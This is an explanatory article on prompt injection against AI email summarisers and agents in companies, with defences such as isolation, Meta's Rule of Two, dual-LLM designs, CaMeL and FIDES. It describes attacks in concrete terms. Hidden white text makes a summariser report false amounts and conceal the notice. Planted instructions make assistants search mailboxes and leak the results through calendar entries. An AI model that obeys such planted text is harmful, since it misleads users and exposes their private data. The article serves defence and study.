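# Sandboxing and Monitoring AI Summarisers and Other Language-Model Components in Enterprise Security

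## Why an AI summariser is part of the attack surface

An AI summariser is a product feature or service that uses a language model to condense emails, documents, meetings or web pages. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece (a "token") from the text so far. Companies now have summarisers in their mail clients, chat tools and browsers. Much of the material comes from outside the company. For example, anyone who knows an employee's address can send an email, and the summariser will process it. The summariser is therefore part of the attack surface, the set of points at which an outsider can feed input into a company's systems.

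In the usual design, ordinary software fetches the content, such as the body of an email, and joins it to instructions the developer wrote in advance. It sends the combined text, called a prompt, to the model, often over the internet to the company that runs the model. It then shows the user whatever text comes back. The security problem starts when the software joins the content to the instructions. The developer knows which sentences are instructions and which are material to summarise, but the model receives them all as one run of text.

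### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this joining by writing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the developer or the user. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described an example that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt.

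Prompt injection is direct when the person using the model types the hostile instruction, and indirect when someone with no direct access to the model places the instruction in content that the model will read later. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, where instructions on a web page steered the model even when the human visitor could not see them. The paper listed email as a delivery route and "arbitrarily wrong summaries" among the threats. A more recent definition, in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), emphasises authority. Under that definition, a system consults an outside source while carrying out a user's legitimate task, and text from that source changes what the system does although the source has no right to direct it.

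Indirect prompt injection matters most for a summariser because the stranger who wrote the email may intend an attack, while the employee who presses "summarise" normally does not.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have seen this confusion of data and commands before. Many websites store records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL, and web developers used to build those commands by joining strings, much as developers now build prompts. In Willison's example, a program looks up a user by pasting the visitor's input between the quotation marks of `select * from users where username = ''`. A visitor who types a closing quotation mark and then `drop table users;` ends the developer's command and starts a new one that deletes the table.

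Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder, `select * from users where username = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the command's structure before it fills in the placeholder, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works for SQL and fails for prompts. SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to tell code from data, but natural language has no grammar of that kind. The same sentence, "Send the figures to Maria by Friday", is an order when the user types it and a fact to report when it appears in someone else's email.

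In 2022, Willison hoped for a model interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. One GPT-3 variant already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but attacks in the input field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language model architecture of the time.

Developers mark the boundary in other ways, such as putting delimiters around the email, adding a warning that the email's text is untrusted, or using the role labels that model providers supply to separate the user's words from material fetched by a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current methods of separation as best-effort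 heuristics.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation, based on measurements, of why the labels fail. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. The training text was the same under every label, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then put a short conversation about gardening entirely under the "user" label. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probes still gave an average probability of 85% to reasoning and only 2% to user text. The style of the text, which an attacker controls, therefore outweighed the label, which the provider controls. The degree of role confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group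 with the least role confusion to 70% in the group with the most.

There is a theoretical argument as well. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a standard model turns each token into a vector by the same lookup, whoever wrote it. The word "write" yields the same vector in the developer's instruction and in the stranger's email. Suppose a detector has to decide from such a representation whether its source is trusted, and that both sources are equally common. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is then

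½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap at all, so the error falls to zero only if there is no overlap. For the raw vectors, shared vocabulary guarantees some. For the deeper representations, which also carry context, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it, though the gardening experiment suggests that the assumption is fair.

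The rest of the proof concerns how untrusted text affects a model's decisions, such as whether to call a tool. The text enters the same computation that produces those decisions, and a finite amount of training cannot guarantee that they stay the same under every re-encoding of the same content. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside a model of this design can guarantee perfect prevention. This consistency is a bare minimum, since a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however encoded, would also have it. The theorem does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or that leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model.

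Resistance to prompt injection is not guaranteed, but failure rates can still be low, and they have fallen substantially. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes indirect injection benchmark results that Anthropic, the model's developer, published in July 2026. An attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the external benchmark.

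These numbers should influence which model a company chooses, but they don't make the model a security boundary. An attacker can easily send fifteen emails, and at a 2.0% success rate about one such series in fifty gets through. Even 129 failures in a row, if treated as independent, are compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that 99% is good enough because no security fix is perfect, noting that a correctly used parameterised query stops SQL injection every time.

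### The inherently confusable deputy

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it can undermine the defences that developers choose. In one example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview, and the system complies. A database engine separates instructions from data, so a fix can enforce that separation, but a language model only predicts the next token. Training the model to favour instructions, or marking the CV as data, therefore adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

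David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the term with a story about a compiler at Tymshare, a computer time-sharing company. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

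Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's request, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. The remedy was a "capability", a single token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. With the user's capability for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, the compiler could no longer confuse the two sources of authority.

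So the classical confused deputy can be fixed, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because nothing inside it keeps the two sources of authority apart. Engineers can therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but cannot eliminate the risk, and a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C says there is "a good chance" that a proper fix will never come, which is weaker than a proof, but the measurements and the theorem above support the same conclusion.

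Deterministic safeguards in ordinary software should therefore limit what the system can do. They should take priority over filters, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways to get past a list of forbidden phrases. David C also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Companies should be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

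Most measures in this field are forms of isolation, logging or monitoring. Isolation means running a component so that controls outside it limit the data, files, networks and tools it can reach. Logging means recording what the component received, produced and did, so that an investigator can reconstruct events. Monitoring means checking those records for signs of attack as they arrive and alerting someone who can respond.

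### The Forcepoint experiment

In a simple test from August 2026, Gibney, at the security company Forcepoint, attacked a bare email summariser (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). Gibney built an add-in for Microsoft's Outlook mail program in an isolated test account with synthetic data. The add-in passed each email to a short script, which merged the headers and body into a single string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The developer's instruction said only that the model was an email summariser and should summarise the email provided.

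Gibney prepared two versions of one business email. The injected version contained an extra notice in white, zero-size type, which instructed the summariser to treat the visible text as a superseded draft, to report different facts and not to mention the notice. In Outlook, the two emails looked the same except for extra white space above the sign-off. The model received 1,009 characters, made up of the 537 visible to the recipient and 472 of injected text. The hidden styling survived transport and display when a program sent the message, although Outlook's editor strips such styling from pasted text.

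Gibney fixed four outcomes before the runs and then summarised each version ten times.

| What the summary stated | Clean email | Injected email |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of EUR 46,200 (false) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 September 2026, 14:00 (false) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The name "Diego Siciliani" (genuine) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Deadline of 21 August 2026 (genuine) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the injected summaries mixed the two sets of facts or mentioned the notice or the supposed draft, so a reader had no reason to be suspicious. Timing was not a useful clue either. Apart from the first run, the injected summaries arrived slightly faster, probably because they were shorter.

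Gibney acknowledges the test's limits. It used one message and one model, with no guardrails, which Gibney calls the most vulnerable way to build such a system. It combined invisible text with a planted instruction, so it cannot show the effect of either alone. It also ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from the model's choice of words, so ten runs are close to one run repeated ten times. The "10 of 10" result therefore shows that the attack is reproducible in this setup, but gives little evidence of how often it would work on other emails or models. Gibney expects similar results from other models in an unguarded pipeline but did not test any. In a report on the experiment by the security company ReversingLabs, Gibney goes further and says the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions, a claim that a laboratory test without guardrails cannot support.

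Commercial products have shown the same weakness, though less consistently. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) covers a July 2025 demonstration in which invisible text in an email put a false security alert, with a fake support number, into Google Gemini's summary. When Kev Breen of the security company Immersive repeated the demonstration, the summary included the alert but opened with a statement that the email contained a hidden warning. Google said at the time that it had seen no active attacks of this kind.

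Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda analysed a real phishing campaign whose emails contained a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and concealed text for the AI assistant. The concealed text could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Steve Wilson, who founded and co-chairs the generative AI security project at the non-profit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the weakness is real but that he had seen no evidence of routine, large-scale use.

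### Three grades of component

Wilson also distinguished AI that produces only a summary from AI that can reach sensitive data or tools, which is the most important distinction for defence. In the first case, a successful injection leads to false information, missing facts or a bad decision. In the second, the same injection can disclose that data or take actions with the user's privileges. Splitting the second case in two gives three useful grades of component: text-only, searching and acting.

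A text-only component, such as Forcepoint's test summariser, receives one piece of content and returns text to a person. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that filtering inputs and outputs is enough to protect such a component. That seems to overestimate filtering for a summariser, because a false invoice amount looks like any other amount, and a false summary crosses no technical boundary that a control could guard.

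A searching component can also look through the company's mail, documents or chats, usually with the permissions of the employee using it. An outsider's email can then influence which internal records the model retrieves. Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026) describes tests by the company Permiso Security on Microsoft's Copilot assistant in two Outlook interfaces and in Teams. Copilot sometimes ignored or refused the planted instruction, and Teams was the most susceptible. In one successful attack, Copilot searched for internal information, following the instruction in the email. The attacker still needs a way to get the retrieved data out, as in the EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacks on such assistants. The differences between interfaces also show that the grade and the exposure depend on the deployment as well as the model, and a button marked "summarise" may run a component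 of any of the three grades.

An acting component can make changes, such as sending mail, editing records, making payments or running code. Such components are agents, which Chu defines as systems that keep state, plan a series of steps and alter their environment through tools. Narisetty and colleagues argue that when a component can act, a content failure becomes an authorisation failure. David C measures the impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker held the component's tools directly. Government agencies have begun to treat agents as a separate subject. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

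TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs sent an email to a Gmail account that the AI agent Manus could read. Manus recognised their first hidden instruction as malicious and warned the owner. The researchers then disguised a harmless piece of code in an unusual encoding, and Manus ran it on its own server while decoding the email. Manus warned the owner again, but only after the code had run. The flaw has since been patched.

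## Listing what the summariser can reach, and cutting it down

If a stranger's email can steer the model, the damage depends on what the model can reach. A security team therefore starts by listing every language-model component in the company, then removes any access a component does not need.

### Finding every deployment

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security, recommends an inventory covering pilots as well as production systems. For each agent, the security team records an accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data the agent can reach, and the actions it can take. For a summariser, the team should also record where its output goes and who can write into its input, which is often anyone with an email account.

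Components the company built are usually easy to find, because some team asked for money and credentials. Features inside office suites are harder to find, since they can arrive without a project or a purchase. CPO Magazine reports that Copilot Chat's AI features rolled out gradually to Microsoft 365 business customers from September 2025. Microsoft lists Copilot chat features in Teams, Outlook on the web and the Edge browser. Customers can also build agents in Copilot Studio and publish them to Copilot (Microsoft, 2026). A single inventory row for "Copilot" is too coarse, because Teams and Outlook differed in how easily a planted instruction worked in Permiso's tests. The suite's administration settings and the list of outside apps with permission to read mail are good places to start looking.

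The inventory also goes out of date. A connector, the software that links a model to another service, might only be able to read records today but be able to change them after next month's update. OpenAI advises companies to keep any new action switched off until the connector's owner has reviewed it. Actions the company cannot reverse are also worth recording. For example, Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini cannot undo an event that a user created while the voice mode, Gemini Live, was on in the background.

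### Measuring reach and harm

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments:

- The **reachable surface** is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm still possible after the company's security controls have been enforced.
- The **maximum completed effect** is the most serious result the agent can bring about by itself, before a person or a separate control has to decide whether it may go on.

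The word "enforced" matters in the second definition. A mail server that refuses to forward mail shrinks the blast radius, but a prompt instruction never to forward it does not, because the model may ignore the instruction. OpenAI treats a second model that reviews proposed actions as an advisory check, and recommends that companies never rely on such checks alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

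OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is large because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Requiring a person to approve each reply reduces the maximum completed effect, because the agent cannot send one by itself. But by then the agent has already read the records and may have another permitted way to disclose them, so a company that controlled only the sending of replies would underestimate the blast radius.

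The measures have no units and no formula, so two reviewers could rank the same deployments differently. They are most useful for comparing one deployment before and after a change, and for making a reviewer identify which independent decision, if any, could stop a hostile email from leading to a serious outcome.

### What the provider controls and what the company controls

The model's provider will run some of the controls. In what OpenAI calls an enterprise-managed deployment, the company runs the harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The company also manages credentials and access, while the provider runs the model and processes the text it is sent. In a platform-managed deployment, the provider runs the harness too, and takes on more of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping each customer's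 data separate from the others'. The company still decides who may use the assistant, which data it may reach and when an action needs approval.

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, also assigns work to the suppliers of tools and harnesses, the outside sites that agents visit, and the users who grant permissions. It advises giving each party guidance only on the layers it controls. A company that buys a finished assistant cannot retrain the model, and the provider cannot know that one manager's mailbox holds the papers for a merger. The inventory should therefore list who enforces each control and, if that is the provider, what evidence the provider can supply that the control works.

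### A firm with 50,000 external messages a day

Consider a hypothetical firm whose mail assistant summarises 50,000 external messages a day. The assistant can also search the mailbox of the employee it serves and create calendar entries. The firm runs the harness on its own servers and calls a model that a provider hosts. Before any cuts, its inventory row looks like this:

| Inventory field | Entry for the mail assistant |
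|---|---|
| Owner | The manager of the firm's mail service |
| Purpose | Summarise incoming external mail for employees |
| Who can write into its input | Anyone who knows an employee's address |
| Data it can read | The employee's whole mailbox, including old mail |
| Tools | Mailbox search; creation of calendar entries with a title, description and guests |
| Where its output goes | The employee's screen; the calendar; any guest who receives an invitation |
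| Who controls what | The firm: harness, permissions and tools. The provider: the model |
| Hard to reverse | An invitation that has reached an outsider |
| Maximum completed effect | Private mail disclosed to a stranger, with no human decision on the way |

At 50,000 messages a day, even a low failure rate produces failures. If one message in a thousand carried a planted instruction, there would be 50 attempts a day. At the 0.2% single-attempt success rate that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5, one would succeed about every ten days. The share of hostile mail is invented and the benchmark rate may not carry over to this firm, but the calculation shows why the firm has to plan for some attacks succeeding.

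OpenAI recommends tracing a path from low-trust text to a consequential effect, and then looking for the independent boundary that limits it. In the firm, one such path runs as follows:

1. A stranger sends a sales manager an ordinary enquiry. Hidden text below it requests a mailbox search for "contract renewal" and a calendar entry that contains the results, with the stranger as a guest.
2. The harness puts the whole message into the prompt.
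3. The model calls the search tool. The mail server allows the search because the manager may read her own mail.
4. The model calls the calendar tool and copies the results into the description. The calendar server sends the invitation to the stranger.
5. The manager sees an accurate summary of the enquiry.

Every permission check on this path passes because the servers check only the manager's authority. As OpenAI observes, a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without authorising everything the agent might do there. The path has no independent boundary, and OpenAI advises placing one as close as possible to the effect. Here that means having the calendar server refuse outside guests on any entry the assistant creates.

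### Lowering the model's privileges to the sender's

David C repeats a more general rule of thumb for cutting access, which is that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose message it reads. A model that reads email from random outsiders should therefore have no access to privileged tools.

A stranger can send the sales manager a message but cannot search her mailbox or create calendar entries in her name. Under the rule, the assistant should not be able to do either while it summarises the stranger's message. The harness must withhold both tools before the model reads the message, because afterwards the model may be under the stranger's influence. The assistant then becomes a text-only component for external mail, so a successful injection can change the summary but cannot fetch anything or write anywhere.

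The rule is harder to apply when one prompt contains text from several people. If the manager asks what the firm agreed with a customer, the search will return her colleagues' messages as well as the customer's. Applied strictly, the rule would reduce the assistant's privileges to those of the least trusted author, so the assistant couldn't use the calendar tool for the rest of that session. Splitting the work between two models can recover some of the lost usefulness.

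The harness also has to identify who wrote the text. Microsoft is testing a control that depends on this as part of its data loss prevention (DLP) system, a set of rules that restrict where protected information can go. When an administrator switches the control on, Copilot can no longer find, summarise or draw on email from outside the organisation. According to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), the control is off by default. It entered public preview in June 2026, and Microsoft has postponed general availability from January to June 2027.

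Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test of the preview in which Copilot could not find a message from Google about payments, although it was still in the inbox. The block also covered mail that had arrived before the rule existed, so the same question can get a different answer once the rule takes effect.

Microsoft's service classifies email as internal or external by comparing the sender's domain with the organisation's list of domains. This can be too strict, since it treats mail from a sister company as external even when the two companies have linked their Microsoft systems. It is presumably too lenient when a colleague forwards a stranger's email, because the stranger's text then arrives from an internal address.

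Blocking all external mail would also end the hypothetical firm's service, which exists to summarise that mail. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests using an administrative unit (a defined group of accounts) to apply the block only to likely targets, such as executives. Microsoft's documentation from spring 2026 listed such units as unsupported for Copilot policies, so a company should test this before relying on it. Removing the summariser's tools makes more sense for the firm than blocking the mail.

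### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Employees will still want an assistant that can search and schedule, so the firm needs a way to judge which combinations of access are dangerous. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The firm's assistant has all three. Each looks reasonable by itself, so OpenAI recommends that reviewers test capabilities together as well as individually.

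Of the three capabilities, the ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook. Willison points out that any tool able to make a web request can send out stolen data, whether it calls another service, loads an image or offers a link for the user to click. In one case, a single connector for the code-hosting service GitHub had all three capabilities. It could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route the data takes out. A company that combines tools from different suppliers has to find and block these routes itself.

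A flaw in Google's Gemini assistant, which researchers disclosed in January 2026, shows that data can leak through a feature as ordinary as creating a calendar event. The Hacker News describes how the security company Miggo sent a target a calendar invitation with a prompt in its description. The prompt took effect only when the target asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether there were any meetings on Tuesday, which led Gemini to read the invitation along with the other entries. Following the prompt, Gemini summarised the target's private meetings for a particular day, created a new event with the summary in its description, and gave the target a harmless reply. In many company calendar configurations, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

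Gemini needed only permission to create a calendar event, not to send an email or open a web page. Most reviewers would class that permission as a way of changing the user's own calendar, but a sharing setting in another part of the system made it a way to leak data. An inventory that records "can create calendar entries" without recording who can read them would miss this path. Praetorian, another security company quoted by The Hacker News, extends the point to any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to.

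Dataconomy (2026) reports that the attack also got past a separate, isolated model that Google used to detect malicious prompts, because the attack's instructions looked innocuous. Users ask Gemini to summarise a day's meetings and to create events. Google has since fixed the flaw.

Besides banning outside guests, the firm should therefore have the calendar server mark every entry from the assistant as private, so that a colleague's or partner's account cannot read the entry's description.

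### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's three capabilities describe data theft only. An injected instruction can also delete records or send a payment without any secret leaving the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third capability to cover such harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

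- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A session here means work that shares one context, the text available to the model. If a task needs all three properties and cannot start again with a fresh context, the agent should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

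Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to collect private mail and forward it. To remove A, the developer can limit the assistant to reading mail from trusted senders. To remove B, the developer can run it without sensitive data, for example in a test environment. To restrict C, the developer can let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

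An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to private data, then makes a one-way switch to internal systems with its outside communication disabled. The untrusted text stays in its context after the switch, so the company would also have to stop the agent from changing those internal systems, because C covers both changes and outside communication.

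In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available but objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and changes state can do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

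Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule but makes it harder to apply, because B and C now overlap. If the firm removed mailbox search but kept the calendar tool, the assistant would still have A, B and C, and the firm would not have satisfied the rule. The calendar tool gives the assistant both B and C, because an employee's calendar is a sensitive system. Two teams that disagree about which systems are sensitive will count differently.

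The limit to one session leaves another gap, because an assistant may later read text that it wrote in an earlier session. If it copies part of a stranger's email into a calendar description, a later session may read that description as the employee's own note. The Gemini prompt sat in a calendar in much the same way. The firm therefore needs to mark entries that come from outside mail and treat them as untrusted when the assistant reads them again.

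Human approval, the rule's fallback, takes more of employees' time as volume grows. If one external message in fifty led to a proposed calendar entry, the firm's employees would face 1,000 approvals a day between them. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval works poorly for background processes. The Frontier Model Forum says some forms of approval may create only an illusion of oversight. The firm should reserve approval for actions where a mistake would matter and the employee can spot it.

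Meta also says that the rule does not cover less serious outcomes, such as misinformation in the agent's response. For a summariser, that may be the main harm. Forcepoint's test assistant had no tools and still reported the wrong amount.

With these limits in mind, the firm can divide its assistant's work into three kinds of session:

| Session | What the model reads | Tools | Harm still possible |
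|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising an external message | That message only | None | A false or incomplete summary |
| Answering a question from the mailbox | Mail from colleagues and outsiders | Search | A false answer; disclosure through a link or image in the answer |
| Creating a calendar entry | One message and the employee's request | A private entry with no guests, after the employee confirms it | A wrong entry that the employee confirms |

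The stranger's message can no longer start a search, and nothing the assistant writes to the calendar reaches an outsider. The assistant is also less convenient, because an employee who wants to find a document and schedule a meeting about it has to make two requests and invite outside guests by hand. Employees may dislike this, and OpenAI warns that excessive friction can push people towards tools that the company does not govern at all.

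### A permission control that failed silently

Restricting what a summariser can reach limits the possible damage only while the restriction works. In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot disabled one such restriction, and nearly two weeks passed between the first customer reports and Microsoft's advisory.

This control lets a company exclude email with a chosen sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", from Copilot's answers. Copilot runs with the permissions of the person using it, so the company cannot give it a narrower account. Instead, the company relies on rules in Microsoft's software to hold back material that the employee may read but Copilot should not.

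Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a fault that let Copilot Chat use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders as if the rule did not exist. Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue". After Microsoft had repaired the fault in his organisation, Tony Redmond, who runs the site, sent a message with the Confidential label about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content, which is how the rule should behave.

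Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, though it is unclear whether the fault began that day or earlier. Microsoft logged it as advisory CW1226324 on 3 February and, according to The Stack, began deploying a fix within three hours. The advisory described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which gave little hint that a security rule had failed. The advisory went largely unnoticed for two weeks until BleepingComputer reported on it. On 19 February, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the last affected customers.

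Microsoft stated that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its access controls remained intact. This is plausible, since the affected messages were in the user's own Sent Items and Drafts, and there is no evidence that an attacker exploited the fault. But the rule was meant to keep those messages from the assistant, and it failed. If a planted instruction had steered Copilot during those weeks, Copilot could have read confidential mail. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud division, told The Stack that a customer's security depends on the provider's latest code release.

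The failure was silent because Copilot kept producing summaries, and nothing on the screen showed that a rule should have blocked them. Redmond, who writes about Copilot for a living, did not notice that his own organisation was affected until a reader's comment drew his attention to it. Microsoft launched the email rule in preview in 2025 without alerts or audit records, and had added alerts for Copilot policies by spring 2026. But these alerts are triggered when a rule blocks something, so they do not reveal when a rule has failed to run.

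The firm can detect this kind of failure by repeating Redmond's test. It places a labelled message containing an invented phrase in every mail folder, asks the assistant about each phrase every day, and raises an alarm if the assistant returns any of the content. Testing only the inbox would have missed the Copilot fault. The firm can test its other cuts the same way, by sending one harmless external message with a request to search the mailbox and another with a request to create a calendar entry with an outside guest.

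The tests should also cover material outside the rule's scope, so that nobody assumes the rule protects it. According to Microsoft's documentation from spring 2026, the label rule did not cover calendar invitations or email sent before 1 January 2025, and DLP could not scan files that users uploaded into a prompt. Policy changes could take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so a test run straight after a change may give the wrong result.

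## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The firm's three kinds of session keep a stranger's email away from powerful tools, but an employee who wants both a summary and a calendar entry has to ask twice. Splitting the work between two models inside the application can reduce this inconvenience somewhat. A planner model receives the user's request and chooses the tools, while a reader model with no tools processes the stranger's email.

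Willison proposed this division in April 2023 as the "dual LLM" (large language model) pattern. Its weak point is the reader's answer, because a reader that has followed a planted instruction may include another one in its answer, which could then steer the planner. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to prevent this. The application can restrict the reader to a fixed type of answer, such as a number or a yes or no, and reject anything else. Or it can store the answer in a variable such as `$VAR` and show the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then request that `$VAR` be sent to a colleague, and ordinary software fills in the text when it makes the call.

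### One request through CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), extends this design by having the planner write its whole plan as a computer program. Suppose the firm's sales manager selects a message and types "summarise this supplier's email and put the meeting in my calendar". In simplified form, the planner might write:

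```
email   = read_email(selected_message)
summary = reader("Summarise this email", email, returns=text)
meeting = reader("Find the meeting", email, returns={date, start, end})
create_event(title="Supplier meeting", when=meeting, guests=[])
show(summary)
```

The request then goes through five steps:

1. The planner writes the program from the manager's request and the list of available tools. It has not seen the email, so nothing in the email can affect which tools the plan uses or in what order.
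2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it fetches the email, it attaches a label recording where the text came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the reader twice, once for the summary and once for the date and times. Both answers inherit the email's label.
4. Before calling the calendar tool, the interpreter runs a security policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions that inspect a tool call and its arguments, then allow or deny it with a reason. The firm's policy might accept a date from any source but accept guests only from the manager's own request.
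5. The calendar tool creates the entry, and the manager sees the summary.

Suppose hidden text in the email tells the model to move the meeting to Friday and invite a stranger. The reader may follow these instructions, and the entry will then have the wrong date, because Friday is a valid date and the policy accepts dates from the email. But the reader cannot add the stranger's address, because its answer can contain only a date and two times, and the planner set the guest list to empty before the interpreter fetched the email.

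The label matters when the manager asks the assistant to invite everyone the supplier mentions, because the guest list must then come from the reader. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, gives a similar example, in which the reader extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address is still labelled untrusted when it reaches the policy check, so the policy can block the call.

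The wrong date could still make the manager miss the meeting. The summary is not an independent check on the calendar entry, because both come from the same email and may contain the same false date.

### Labels for who wrote the data and who may read it

Microsoft's FIDES uses labels without requiring a complete program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, which can record who may have written it, and a confidentiality label, which can record who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the software takes the union of the writers and the intersection of the readers. For example, if the manager and the finance director may read a price list, and the manager and the supplier may read an email, then only the manager may read a text based on both:

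{manager, finance director} ∩ {manager, supplier} = {manager}

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the call and its arguments have trusted labels. The second allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. The second policy would stop the assistant from sending the combined text to the supplier, even if an attacker had gained complete control of the model through a planted instruction. Developers can also set different rules for different arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

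However, once an ordinary agent has read one untrusted email, everything it produces is labelled untrusted, and the first policy blocks most useful actions. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables. The planner can query the reader about a hidden text, but only for a restricted type of answer. Costa and colleagues rank these types by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy might allow a yes or no from an untrusted email because the attacker then controls only one bit.

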